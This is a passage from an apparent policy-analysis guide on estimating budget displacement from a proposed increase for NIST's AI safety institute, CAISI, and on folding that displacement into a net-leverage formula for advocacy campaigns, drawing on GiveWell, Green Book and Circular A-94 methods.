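Szakal and Thomas Gates, who directs NIST's budget office, say that NIST settles its request first with the Department of Commerce and then with the White House budget office before it reaches Congress. The White House office's reply to a department, known as the passback, is probably the most useful document from either round.

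| Evidence | Total fixed first (rate near 1) | Total raised for CAISI (rate near 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Passback | One sum for the laboratories, which NIST then divided | A separate addition for CAISI |
| NIST's draft before CAISI's increase | Other lines higher than in the final request | Other lines already at their final level |
| AI funding in the 2026 request | Some other amount | $51.0 million |
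| Answers from budget staff | NIST could have kept the money for other work | NIST would have lost the money |

Only the third item is normally public. It is also the weakest, for the reason just given.

When interviewing budget staff, an analyst should ask whether NIST would have kept the $17.0 million for other laboratory work if the White House had refused the increase. This is better than asking what NIST cut to pay for CAISI, which staff can easily answer by listing whatever budgets fell that year. The analyst should ask NIST and Commerce separately, because someone defending the quantum programme has a reason to blame CAISI, while someone defending CAISI has a reason to call the money new.

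Congress could ask, on the record, what NIST gave up for CAISI. The House Science Committee's briefing paper for its July 2026 hearing with Kratsios doesn't list this among its three key questions, which cover research priorities, national security and standards of scientific practice, but a member could still ask it in writing.

### A different answer in the House

The displacement rate can change when a different body makes the decision. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommends exactly $1 billion for NIST's research account in its report on the 2027 bill. Member-requested projects take part of that, and the laboratories get the remaining $725.4 million. The round total suggests that the committee set it before dividing it, so any increase for CAISI probably displaces other work in the account at a rate close to 1.

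The increase is also much smaller than the one requested. The committee provides "up to" $15 million for CAISI, which is at most $5.5 million more than a proportional share of the reduced laboratory total. The money has to cover a new grant programme for securing AI chips and verifying their location, so testing may gain little.

Quantum science is protected this time, because the committee recommends funding it at no less than its 2026 level. If NIST spends $90.0 million on quantum science and $15.0 million on CAISI, funding for its remaining laboratory work falls from $742.9 million to $620.4 million, or 16.5%. Most of that cut would occur even without CAISI's increase, but the programmes cut to fund CAISI would be different from those under the request.

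Neither version is law. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and according to Akin, they will have considerably more influence over the final amounts if Congress extends the stopgap budget into the new year instead of finishing the bills in December. An analyst should therefore treat each estimate as applying only to the version it was based on, and redo it when Congress passes an act.

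### Why a regression on NIST's budget cannot settle it

A regression would estimate how much other laboratory spending falls, on average, when CAISI's budget line rises, but NIST's budget changes too much for other reasons for that estimate to be reliable. NIST's research account rose by $127 million in 2024, fell by $223 million in 2025 and rose by $392 million in 2026. These changes are between 7 and 23 times the $17.0 million increase proposed for CAISI.

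Removing the member-requested projects helps, but it still leaves annual changes in laboratory funding of −$33.3 million, zero and −$13.3 million. CAISI's line changed only once in those three years, when it began, and no statistical method can separate the effect of that change from the effects of everything else that happened in 2024.

Adding the 2027 request would introduce another kind of noise, since requests and appropriations can differ widely. For 2026, the administration requested $707.2 million for the laboratories and Congress provided $843.9 million (NIST, 2026). The $136.7 million gap is eight times CAISI's proposed increase. Staff numbers are no easier to use. An earlier NIST budget briefing reports staff reductions of about 420, so a transfer of ten people to CAISI would be hard to detect in the totals.

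A rough calculation shows how much data a reliable estimate would need. Suppose spending on an agency's other research varies by $50 million a year, measured as a standard deviation, for reasons unrelated to its safety line. With n independent increases of x million dollars each, and a perfect comparison for every one, the standard error of the displacement rate is

50 / (x√n).

A single increase of $17.0 million gives a standard error of about 2.9, which is too large to usefully estimate a rate that probably lies between 0 and 1. Narrowing the 95% range to about 0.5 either side would take roughly 140 increases of that size, or four of $100 million each. Displacement could therefore be detectable in a programme the size of NIH's Alzheimer's research but not in one the size of CAISI.

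### What larger comparisons could do

A study could pool earmarks from many agencies and test whether other spending fell at those that received one. This assumes that, without the earmarks, other spending would have followed similar trends at agencies that received them and agencies that didn't. That is doubtful if Congress gives earmarks to agencies whose leaders already want the work, a problem Knight also found in highway grants. The agencies also can't share a top line. If the money for an increase at NIST came out of NASA's budget, comparing the two would understate how much NIST's other spending fell.

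Researchers could get better comparisons from close votes, by comparing amendments moving money to a named programme that barely passed with those that barely failed. This method assumes that chance decided the close votes, which can be false when party leaders count votes in advance. Negotiators can also later fund a programme whose amendment failed. Suitable votes are rare. The House committee approved the 2027 bill by only 32 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026), but that vote covered every agency in the bill. Obernolte withdrew his amendment to authorise $100 million for CAISI before a vote, and it would not have moved money anyway.

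To study a single agency, researchers sometimes build a synthetic comparison group, a weighted mixture of other agencies whose combined budget closely followed the agency's before the earmark. They treat any later gap between the two budgets as the earmark's effect, which assumes that the budgets would have kept moving together without it. At NIST, an error of one percentage point in the mixture's path amounts to $8.3 million of other laboratory spending, enough to change the estimated displacement rate by about 0.5. NIST's new budget categories also make it harder to build a long, consistent budget series.

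These methods could produce an average displacement rate for research earmarks, which would be a very useful starting point. They would not show whether the budget office raised NIST's total in 2027.

### Stating the result as a range

An analyst can combine the evidence by giving each reading a probability and revising it in light of each piece of evidence. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the analyst starts with a 70% chance that the laboratory total was set before CAISI's share, because research budgets are tight, and a 30% chance that the budget office raised the total for CAISI. If the first reading means full displacement and the second means none, the expected displacement rate is 0.7.

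The analyst then finds the $22.0 million match and judges that it had a 60% chance of appearing if the budget office raised the total and a 20% chance if it did not. Multiplying each by its starting probability gives 0.18 for a raised total and 0.14 for a fixed one. The chance of a raised total is therefore 0.18 divided by 0.32, or 56%. The expected displacement rate falls to 0.44, and the expected addition to laboratory research rises from $5.1 million to $9.6 million.

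The result is best stated as "between 0 and 1, with a mean of about 0.4 and the ends more likely than the middle". A reader given only the mean would think that NIST's other programmes probably lost about 40 cents per earmarked dollar, when the analyst thinks they probably lost either nearly the whole dollar or nearly nothing.

The judgement about the match should be published too, because the answer depends on it. If the match were only one and a half times as likely under a raised total, the expected rate would be 0.61. A passback that listed CAISI's money separately would be much stronger evidence. If it were 20 times as likely under a raised total, it alone would lower the expected rate from 0.7 to 0.1.

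Displacement rates from other settings belong in the starting probabilities, because averaging them in at the end would treat them as evidence about NIST's 2027 decision, which they are not. They are most useful for estimating how much AI safety itself gains, since the aid studies measure how much money given for a purpose displaces other spending on that purpose.

Those studies suggest a starting range of about zero to 0.6 for the share of AI safety spending displaced. The request shows no sign of early displacement, since it keeps NIST's other AI work at $45.0 million, while a proportional cut would have reduced it to $38.9 million. This makes the lower half of the range more plausible for 2027. If all $17.0 million counts as safety work, the full range implies $6.8 million to $17.0 million of additional safety spending, before allowing for how companies and foundations respond.

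### Common errors and how to spot them

Some errors are visible in the finished estimate.

| Error | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using last year as the baseline | The loser changes when the base year changes | Quantum science loses 31% from 2026 and nothing from 2025 |
| Counting an authorisation as money | No appropriation or spending plan contains the sum | $20 million a year for CAISI in H.R. 9363 |
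| Comparing a multi-year total with one year | The apparent growth is close to the number of years | £240 million looks like 3.6 times £66 million, but covers four years |
| Stopping before later offsets arrive | The rate is near zero in year one, then neighbouring lines or posts shrink | Title I school grants |
| Mixing appropriations with commitments | The same programme grows at very different rates in two columns | NIST's AI work in 2027 |

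The last error is easy to make at NIST because the agency carries unspent money forward. It received $51.0 million for AI in 2025 but committed only $38.2 million. For 2026 it planned to commit $70.0 million, against an appropriation of $56.0 million. The 2027 request puts both figures at $73.0 million, so the appropriation grows by $17.0 million but commitments grow by only $3.0 million. Without the expansion of CAISI, commitments would fall to about $56.9 million once the carried-over money had gone. Most of the increase would therefore maintain the level of activity already planned for 2026. An analyst can use either appropriations or commitments, but has to use the same measure for CAISI and for the programmes that may have paid for it.

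Displacement may not appear in the first year, so estimating it can require several years of data. Suppose CAISI received an extra $17.0 million a year, and the displacement rate was 0 in the first year, 0.3 in the second and 0.6 in the third. Over the three years, CAISI would receive an extra $51.0 million and other work would lose $15.3 million, for an overall displacement rate of 0.3. An evaluation after the first year would have found no displacement.

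## Subtracting displaced spending from a leverage estimate

Gross leverage is the public money an advocacy effort can take credit for, divided by the effort's cost. A $1 million campaign with a one in ten chance of causing a $17 million appropriation has a gross leverage of 1.7.

This treats the $17 million as money that would otherwise have done no good. A displacement estimate identifies the work that lost it, and an analyst then has to judge how much a dollar was worth there. Net leverage subtracts that value:

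net leverage = p × A × (1 − Σ d(j) × v(j)) / C

The symbol Σ means that we multiply each d(j) by its v(j) and add up the results.

### The terms of the formula

A is the appropriation, or only the increase if the budget line already existed. C is the full cost of the effort, including staff time. A group that ran five $1 million campaigns and won one should use $5 million as C to judge its whole record.

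The probability that the appropriation exists because of the effort is p. If several groups were each essential to the appropriation, each can claim the full p, but nobody should add their claims together.

d(j) is the share of the appropriation that came out of use j. The public shares add up to 1 if taxpayers are counted among the uses, and private responses are added to that total. If foundations cut their safety grants by 10 cents for each dollar of the appropriation, that adds a d(j) of 0.1. Crowding in, where they increase their grants in response, adds a negative d(j).

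The last term, v(j), is the value of a dollar in use j relative to a dollar of safety work. If v(j) is 0.2, losing $5 from that use is as bad as losing $1 of safety work. Safety testing that the agency would have paid for anyway has a v(j) of 1, so an earmark that only relabels it adds nothing. For a foundation that moves its safety grants to malaria, v(j) is 1 minus the relative value of the malaria work, because the moved money still does some good.

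The 1 inside the brackets is correct only if every dollar of the appropriation buys a dollar's worth of safety work, which can easily be false. If only $11 million of the $17.0 million increase requested for CAISI pays for safety work and the rest is worth nothing, the 1 becomes about 0.65, although the whole increase displaces spending.

### A worked case

In an invented case, A is $17 million, C is $1 million and p is 0.1. The money comes from three places.

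| Source of the money | Share, d(j) | Relative value, v(j) | d(j) × v(j) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other laboratory work | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Related AI measurement | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Taxpayers | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.27 |

Each dollar of the appropriation displaces the equivalent of 27 cents of safety work, leaving a net gain of 73 cents. Net leverage is 0.1 × 17 × 0.73 / 1, or about 1.24. AI measurement loses a third as much money as the other laboratories, but its loss matters slightly more because its work is much closer to safety.

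An analyst who ignores displacement reports leverage of 1.7, which is 37% too high. Treating every displaced dollar as equal to a safety dollar is the opposite error, because it makes the sum 1 and net leverage 0 whatever the appropriation buys. No public programme would then be worth advocating, since all of them take money from something.

A subtler mistake is to multiply gross leverage by the share of the public money that added to total research spending. That share is 0.2 here, because 80% of the money came from other research, so the result would be 0.34. This is how much research budgets grew per advocacy dollar, which doesn't measure how much good the change did.

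| Term varied | Range | Net leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Value of other laboratory work | 0.05 to 0.6 | 1.39 to 0.83 |
| Value of related AI measurement | 0.3 to 1.0 | 1.38 to 1.14 |
| Value of taxpayers' money | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.25 to 1.16 |
| Probability p | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.62 to 2.48 |

Of the three values, the one for other laboratory work matters most because most of the money comes from there. Raising it by 0.1 lowers net leverage by about 0.10, while the same change to either of the others lowers it by about 0.03. Net leverage depends even more on p, so an analyst with a week to work on this estimate should probably use most of it to find out whether the campaign changed anybody's decision.

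If the campaign's funders could have spent the $1 million directly on safety research, and a private safety dollar does as much good as a public one, the campaign is the better use of the money only if net leverage exceeds 1. In the worked case, net leverage falls to 1 if a dollar of the other laboratory work is worth 0.44 of a safety dollar, or if p is about 0.08.

The threshold changes if the funders would have used their money differently. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, raises this problem for groups that solicit donations for other charities. If $10 spent on such a group brings a charity $20, the $20 may displace other gifts to that charity. The donors would also otherwise have given the money elsewhere, saved it or spent it on themselves.

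The campaign's own donors can also displace one another. GiveWell, which recommends health charities to donors, describes someone who gives $50 to a vitamin programme that GiveWell would have funded anyway (GiveWell, 2021). GiveWell then has $50 more for malaria nets, so the gift in effect pays for nets. Similarly, a donor who pays for a campaign that a foundation would have covered is funding the foundation's next choice.

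### How GiveWell values displaced money

GiveWell has made this kind of correction for years. It calls crowding in "leverage" and crowding out "funging", from fungibility. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) explains that the correction depends on the chance that another funder would have paid for the programme and on the value of what that funder does with its money instead. If the chance is q and the relative value is w, the grant keeps a fraction 1 − q(1 − w) of its value.

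For a programme that gives children malaria medicine, the estimated chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay if the grant didn't was 20% in Sokoto, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. Money from one of those funders, the Global Fund, was about 14% as valuable elsewhere as in this programme. On these figures alone, a grant keeps about 83% of its value in Sokoto and 44% in Togo. In the full estimates, the programme was about 30 times as valuable as giving people cash in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo. With Sokoto's risk of displacement, Togo's figure would have been about 21, so displacement explains roughly half of the gap.

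GiveWell treats displacement as freeing another funder's money to do some good elsewhere, so it adds the value of that good. But an earmark takes money away from other work, so the analyst subtracts the value of that work. Both methods multiply each displaced dollar by its value in the other use.

When a commenter asked whether GiveWell treats displaced money as wasted, GiveWell said it doesn't, and valued a marginal dollar from the Global Fund at about 4.5 times cash. That makes it worth 0.45 of a dollar spent on a programme that just meets GiveWell's usual bar of 10 times cash, but only 0.15 of a dollar spent in Sokoto. A relative value therefore depends as much on the programme that gains the money as on the one that loses it. If developers ignore an AI institute's tests, a dollar spent on the institute is worth less, so the relative value v(j) of everything it displaced goes up.

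GiveWell has acknowledged that figures such as 20% are "necessarily subjective guesses". It has sometimes checked how often other funders paid for programmes it had turned down. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) reports that other funders paid for some of the net distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation had considered but not funded. An analyst of AI safety could similarly check what happened when advocates asked for a budget line and did not get it. If agencies often found the money anyway, both p and the additional spending are probably lower than advocates think.

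GiveWell has also valued time and goods that never appear in a charity's budget. In its estimates for deworming, it counted teachers' time at half its cost (v(j) = 0.5) and drugs donated by companies at nothing (v(j) = 0), since both would probably have been less productive otherwise. The same approach would suit engineers that another agency lends to CAISI.

Evidence can change these guesses substantially. In *Malaria Consortium — SMC Expansion in Chad (June 2025)*, GiveWell (2025) cut its estimate of the risk of crowding out other funders from 30% to 10%. It did so because the Global Fund was short of money and seemed likely to favour treatment over prevention, the main American malaria programme did not work in Chad, and most of the districts had never received the medicine. The resulting adjustment for funging was −7%, with a range of −11% to −4%. Across that range, the overall estimate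 varied only between 16 and 17 times the value of cash, whereas it varied between 5 and 28 times across the range of uncertainty about how many children die of malaria.

Displacement is a larger correction in the worked case, at −27%, but it is still smaller than the uncertainty about p.

### What the British and American rules require

*The Green Book (2026)*, the British Treasury's handbook on appraisal, compares each proposal with "business as usual", meaning what would happen if current arrangements continued. It distinguishes this from doing nothing, since public bodies would still use their existing budgets to pursue their goals. Outcomes that would have occurred anyway are deadweight, and those the proposal causes are its additionality. For the AI Security Institute, business as usual would include whatever DSIT would otherwise have done with the £60 million a year.

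In the handbook, "displacement" has a narrower meaning than in budget analysis. It occurs when better outcomes in one place worsen outcomes nearby, as when a subsidy draws businesses across a county boundary. The losses in the net leverage formula fall under opportunity cost, the value of the next best alternative use of a resource.

HM Treasury's rule on jobs is stricter: it tells officials to assume that everyone hired into a job created by a proposal leaves another job, unless there is compelling evidence to the contrary. An institute that hires 20 specialists would therefore add nobody to the national workforce. The loss to AI safety depends mostly on which jobs they leave, which the rule doesn't cover.

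The equivalent guidance in the United States is Circular A-94. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, revoked the 2023 version and reinstated the 1992 version. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), if a programme replaces similar activities that would have taken place without it, analysts must either record those activities as costs or count only the incremental gains as benefits. An analyst who did both would subtract the same loss twice. The net leverage formula records the losses as costs, so A must be the whole increase, not an estimate of additional spending.

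| Question | GiveWell | Green Book, 2026 | Circular A-94, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does displaced spending enter? | Chance that others would pay, and value of the freed money | Opportunity cost, compared with business as usual | As a cost, or by counting only incremental gains |
| Does raising taxes carry an extra cost? | No such adjustment in the Chad estimate | Generally left out | 25 cents per dollar, in a supplementary analysis |
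| Can one measure compare programmes with different aims? | Yes, in multiples of the value of cash | No | Yes, by net present value where analysts can put a price on the benefits |

The last row shows the most serious disagreement, because v(j) compares programmes with different aims. HM Treasury says that its summary measures should compare only different ways of meeting the same objective. Its *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) adds that the department doesn't allocate money by ranking unlike projects by benefit-cost ratio. The best argument for this caution is that some benefits have no price. The handbook's example is national security, which covers much of an AI security institute's work, so a ratio that omits such benefits would undervalue the institute.

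The argument for GiveWell's practice is that a funder who chooses between two programmes has compared them anyway, and publishing a number lets other people challenge the comparison. That seems right for advocacy, since campaigning for one budget line already implies a judgement about the others.

The Green Book also suggests finding the switching value, the point at which a changed assumption would reverse the conclusion, when an exact value isn't available. In the worked case, the switching value for other laboratory work is 0.44, so the analyst only needs to judge whether a dollar of metrology or quantum research is worth more or less than 44 cents of safety work. This is easier than defending an exact value of 0.2.

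Both governments also count mainly effects on their own people. HM Treasury limits most appraisals to UK residents, and under the American circular, analysts report effects outside the United States separately. Much of the benefit of safer AI may fall abroad. If half of it does, and the benefits of the other laboratory work and of taxpayers' own spending stay at home, a purely national count doubles the value of those two relative to safety work. Assuming the benefits of AI measurement spread abroad as much as those of safety work, its relative value stays the same, and net leverage in the worked case falls from 1.24 to about 1.02.

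### The cost of raising taxes

Taxes discourage some work and investment, so raising a dollar costs society more than a dollar. The Office of Management and Budget puts the extra cost at 25 cents, which it calls a reasonable estimate from the range in academic studies at the time. Economists call the $1.25 total the marginal cost of public funds. For most public investments, its circular requires a supplementary calculation that multiplies public spending by 1.25, so a $17 million programme would be counted as costing $21.25 million. The circular doesn't require this calculation in cost-effectiveness analyses, which suit programmes whose benefits have no price.

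HM Treasury generally leaves these costs out, because ministers settle departmental budgets before they choose among individual proposals. If DSIT turns down a new budget line for AI safety, taxes do not fall, and the department spends the money on something else.

The British rule is sound for decisions within a fixed budget. The argument for the American rule is that budgets can change. If officials ignored the cost of taxation in every programme because somebody else had set the total, the government could spend too much overall. For an earmark, the right rule depends on which budget the money came from. The extra 25 cents applies to emergency money, which comes from taxpayers and borrowing, but not to money that NIST moved from one laboratory to another, because the government would have raised that money anyway.

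In the worked case, the choice hardly matters.

| Treatment | Net leverage |
|---|---|
| No extra cost of taxation | 1.24 |
| Extra 25% on the taxpayers' share only | 1.24 |
| Budget already fixed, so the taxpayers' share comes from other laboratories instead | 1.19 |
| Extra 25% on all displaced spending, by mistake | 1.13 |

The first two rows differ only in the third decimal place because a taxpayer's dollar counts for just 0.05 in this case. The 25-cent figure is more than thirty years old, but doubling it would lower net leverage by less than 0.01. A newer figure would matter more to someone who valued taxpayers' own spending much more highly.

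### Whose values

In the worked case, a dollar of other laboratory work counts as 0.2 and a taxpayer's dollar as 0.05. Others would choose quite different numbers.

| Whose values | Other laboratories | AI measurement | Taxpayers | Net leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A donor who thinks safety far more urgent than anything else | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 1.51 |
| The worked case | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 1.24 |
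| An official who values most NIST work about equally | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.54 |

If a dollar of other laboratory work were worth 1.5 safety dollars and the rest of the worked case stayed the same, net leverage would be slightly negative, so the campaign's success would have done harm.

The best argument for using the donor's values is that the donor has to decide what to do with their own money. They cannot use an estimate based on someone else's values to judge whether advocacy or research better serves their aims. The donor may also have studied the risks from AI more closely than the public has.

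The best argument against using the donor's values to weigh displaced spending is that taxpayers provided the money and other researchers lost it, and neither group agreed to the donor's priorities. Another problem is that advocates would subtract less for displacement the more strongly they believe in their cause.

The right values depend on how the figure will be used. A foundation choosing between grants can use its own, but an advocacy group telling legislators or the public that its campaign was cost-effective needs values that audience could accept, so the official's row may be the fairer test.

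Even people with similar aims disagree more than one might expect. Coefficient Giving compared its methods with GiveWell's in 2022 by analysing a sample of each other's grants. It found the approaches similar, though GiveWell was more sceptical of evidence and counted more secondary benefits. It has since changed how it converts between the two organisations' units, which made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% more favourable.

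Moral judgements affect the values too. GiveWell assigns 116 units of value to preventing a young child's death from malaria and 73 to preventing an older person's. It estimates that 45% of displaced government health spending would go to programmes for children under five. If the deaths prevented followed that split, preventing one would be worth about 92 units on average. Somebody who gave every death the same weight would value the government's spending about a quarter more highly, relative to a programme for young children. There are similar disputes in AI safety over how much to value people who are not yet alive, and these can change v(j) by much more than a quarter.

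The chosen values should at least be consistent with one another. The worked case values other laboratory work at 0.2 and taxpayers' own spending at 0.05, which implies that a dollar of laboratory work is worth four dollars of taxpayers' own spending. DSIT's estimate that £1 of civil research yields £8 in net benefits would imply a ratio of roughly eight, which would raise the value of other laboratory work to 0.4 and put net leverage at about 1.04. The estimate is weak evidence about particular NIST laboratories, but anyone who cites it to support research funding should also use a similar figure when research loses money.

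### When displaced work may do harm

Some advocates think that part of the work an earmark displaces makes AI more dangerous, for example by speeding up the development of more capable systems. If they are right, v(j) is negative for that work, and displacing it raises net leverage.

In the worked example, suppose half of the AI measurement money would have helped companies build more capable models, and the analyst values that half at −0.5. Total displaced value then falls from 0.27 to 0.15, and net leverage rises to about 1.45.

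Official guidance supports, in principle, counting the prevention of harmful spending as a benefit, because both the Green Book and Circular A-94 treat harm as a cost. Setting every negative value to zero would include the good that displaced programmes do but leave out the damage.

The objection is that negative values are easy to abuse. An advocacy group could improve its own figures by calling competing programmes dangerous. It is also hard to know whether a programme's value should be positive or negative, because a better way of measuring what a model can do helps both the people who build models and the people who test them for hazards.

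A reasonable compromise is to allow a negative value only if the analyst assigned it before learning which programmes had lost money, and to also show the result with that value set to zero. Here, setting it to zero gives 1.36. The same scepticism has to apply to the earmark. If measurement research can speed up dangerous AI, so can some of CAISI's work, and the 1 inside the brackets should be lower.

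### Money that continues in later years

Funding often continues after the campaign that won it ends. CAISI received $10 million in each of three years, and advocates can fairly argue that counting only the first year would understate what they achieved. The argument against counting the later years is that Congress decided on each one separately. Other people may have defended the funding, and as concern about AI grew, the government might have created something similar without the original campaign.

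Both arguments are partly right, and the formula can account for both if each year has its own p. In the second year, p is the probability that the money would have been missing that year without the campaign. It normally falls over time. In the example below, the share of the money that comes from related AI measurement also rises from 20% to 40%, and less comes from other laboratories, because offsetting cuts to closely related work can take a few years to appear.

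| Year | p | Displaced value per dollar | Net leverage from that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

The total is about 2.59. Multiplying the original gross leverage by three would have given 5.1.

A discount rate then reduces the weight of later money. The Green Book uses 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, and Circular A-94 uses 7% for public investments, with both rates applied to inflation-adjusted amounts. The choice makes little difference over three years, with totals of 2.52 and 2.46. It matters more over ten years, the Green Book's standard period for most proposals, because a dollar in year ten counts for 71 cents at the British rate and 51 cents at the American one. Before using the British rate, an analyst should check it against HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026).

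C should include the cost of defending the budget line in later years, because counting later appropriations but only the first year's costs overstates the leverage. If the group spends another $300,000 in each of the two later years, the total at the British rate falls from 2.52 to about 1.6.

### Counting the same doubt twice

An analyst who suspects that the administration would have expanded CAISI without any campaign has good reason to lower p. Also counting that money as displaced, on the grounds that it would have been spent on safety anyway, would reduce the estimate twice for the same doubt.

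Suppose an analyst would otherwise set p at 0.2 but sees an even chance that the administration would have made the same increase by itself. Lowering p to 0.1 fully accounts for that chance and gives the worked case's estimate of 1.24. If the analyst also counts half of the money as displaced safety work with a value of 1, the estimate drops to 0.62 because the same chance has been counted twice.

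A doubt belongs in p if knowing for certain that the campaign caused the appropriation would remove it, and in d(j) otherwise. The suspicion about the administration would be removed, so it belongs in p. But if NIST would have spent $6 million of its own on the same tests without the new line, that is true whatever caused the line, so it belongs in d(j) with a value of 1. If the remaining $11 million comes from the three sources in the original proportions, net leverage is 0.80.

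HM Treasury's Green Book has a similar safeguard against counting the same risk twice. Officials must apply a general adjustment for optimism at the start of an appraisal, then reduce it in proportion to the specific risks they have prevented.

Some analysts may prefer to drop p and d(j) and describe two complete budgets, one with the campaign and one without. Double counting is then much harder, because each dollar appears once in each budget. But the formula shows which assumption produced the answer, and it separates terms that rest on different evidence, since interviews with legislative staff bear mostly on p and budget documents mostly on d(j). Writing out the two budgets is still a useful check.

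That check can also show a connection between p and d(j) that the formula misses. A campaign could plausibly lead the White House budget office to raise the laboratory total for CAISI instead of fixing that total first, so p may be higher when displacement is lower.

Suppose the office was equally likely to have raised the total or not. Let p be 0.15 and the displaced value 0.07 if it did, and 0.05 and 0.47 if it did not. The averages are still 0.1 and 0.27, and applying the formula to them gives 1.24. The correct expected value is 1.41, which comes from calculating net leverage for each possibility and then averaging. If the two values of p were reversed, so that the campaign was more likely to matter under a fixed total, the expected value would be 1.07.
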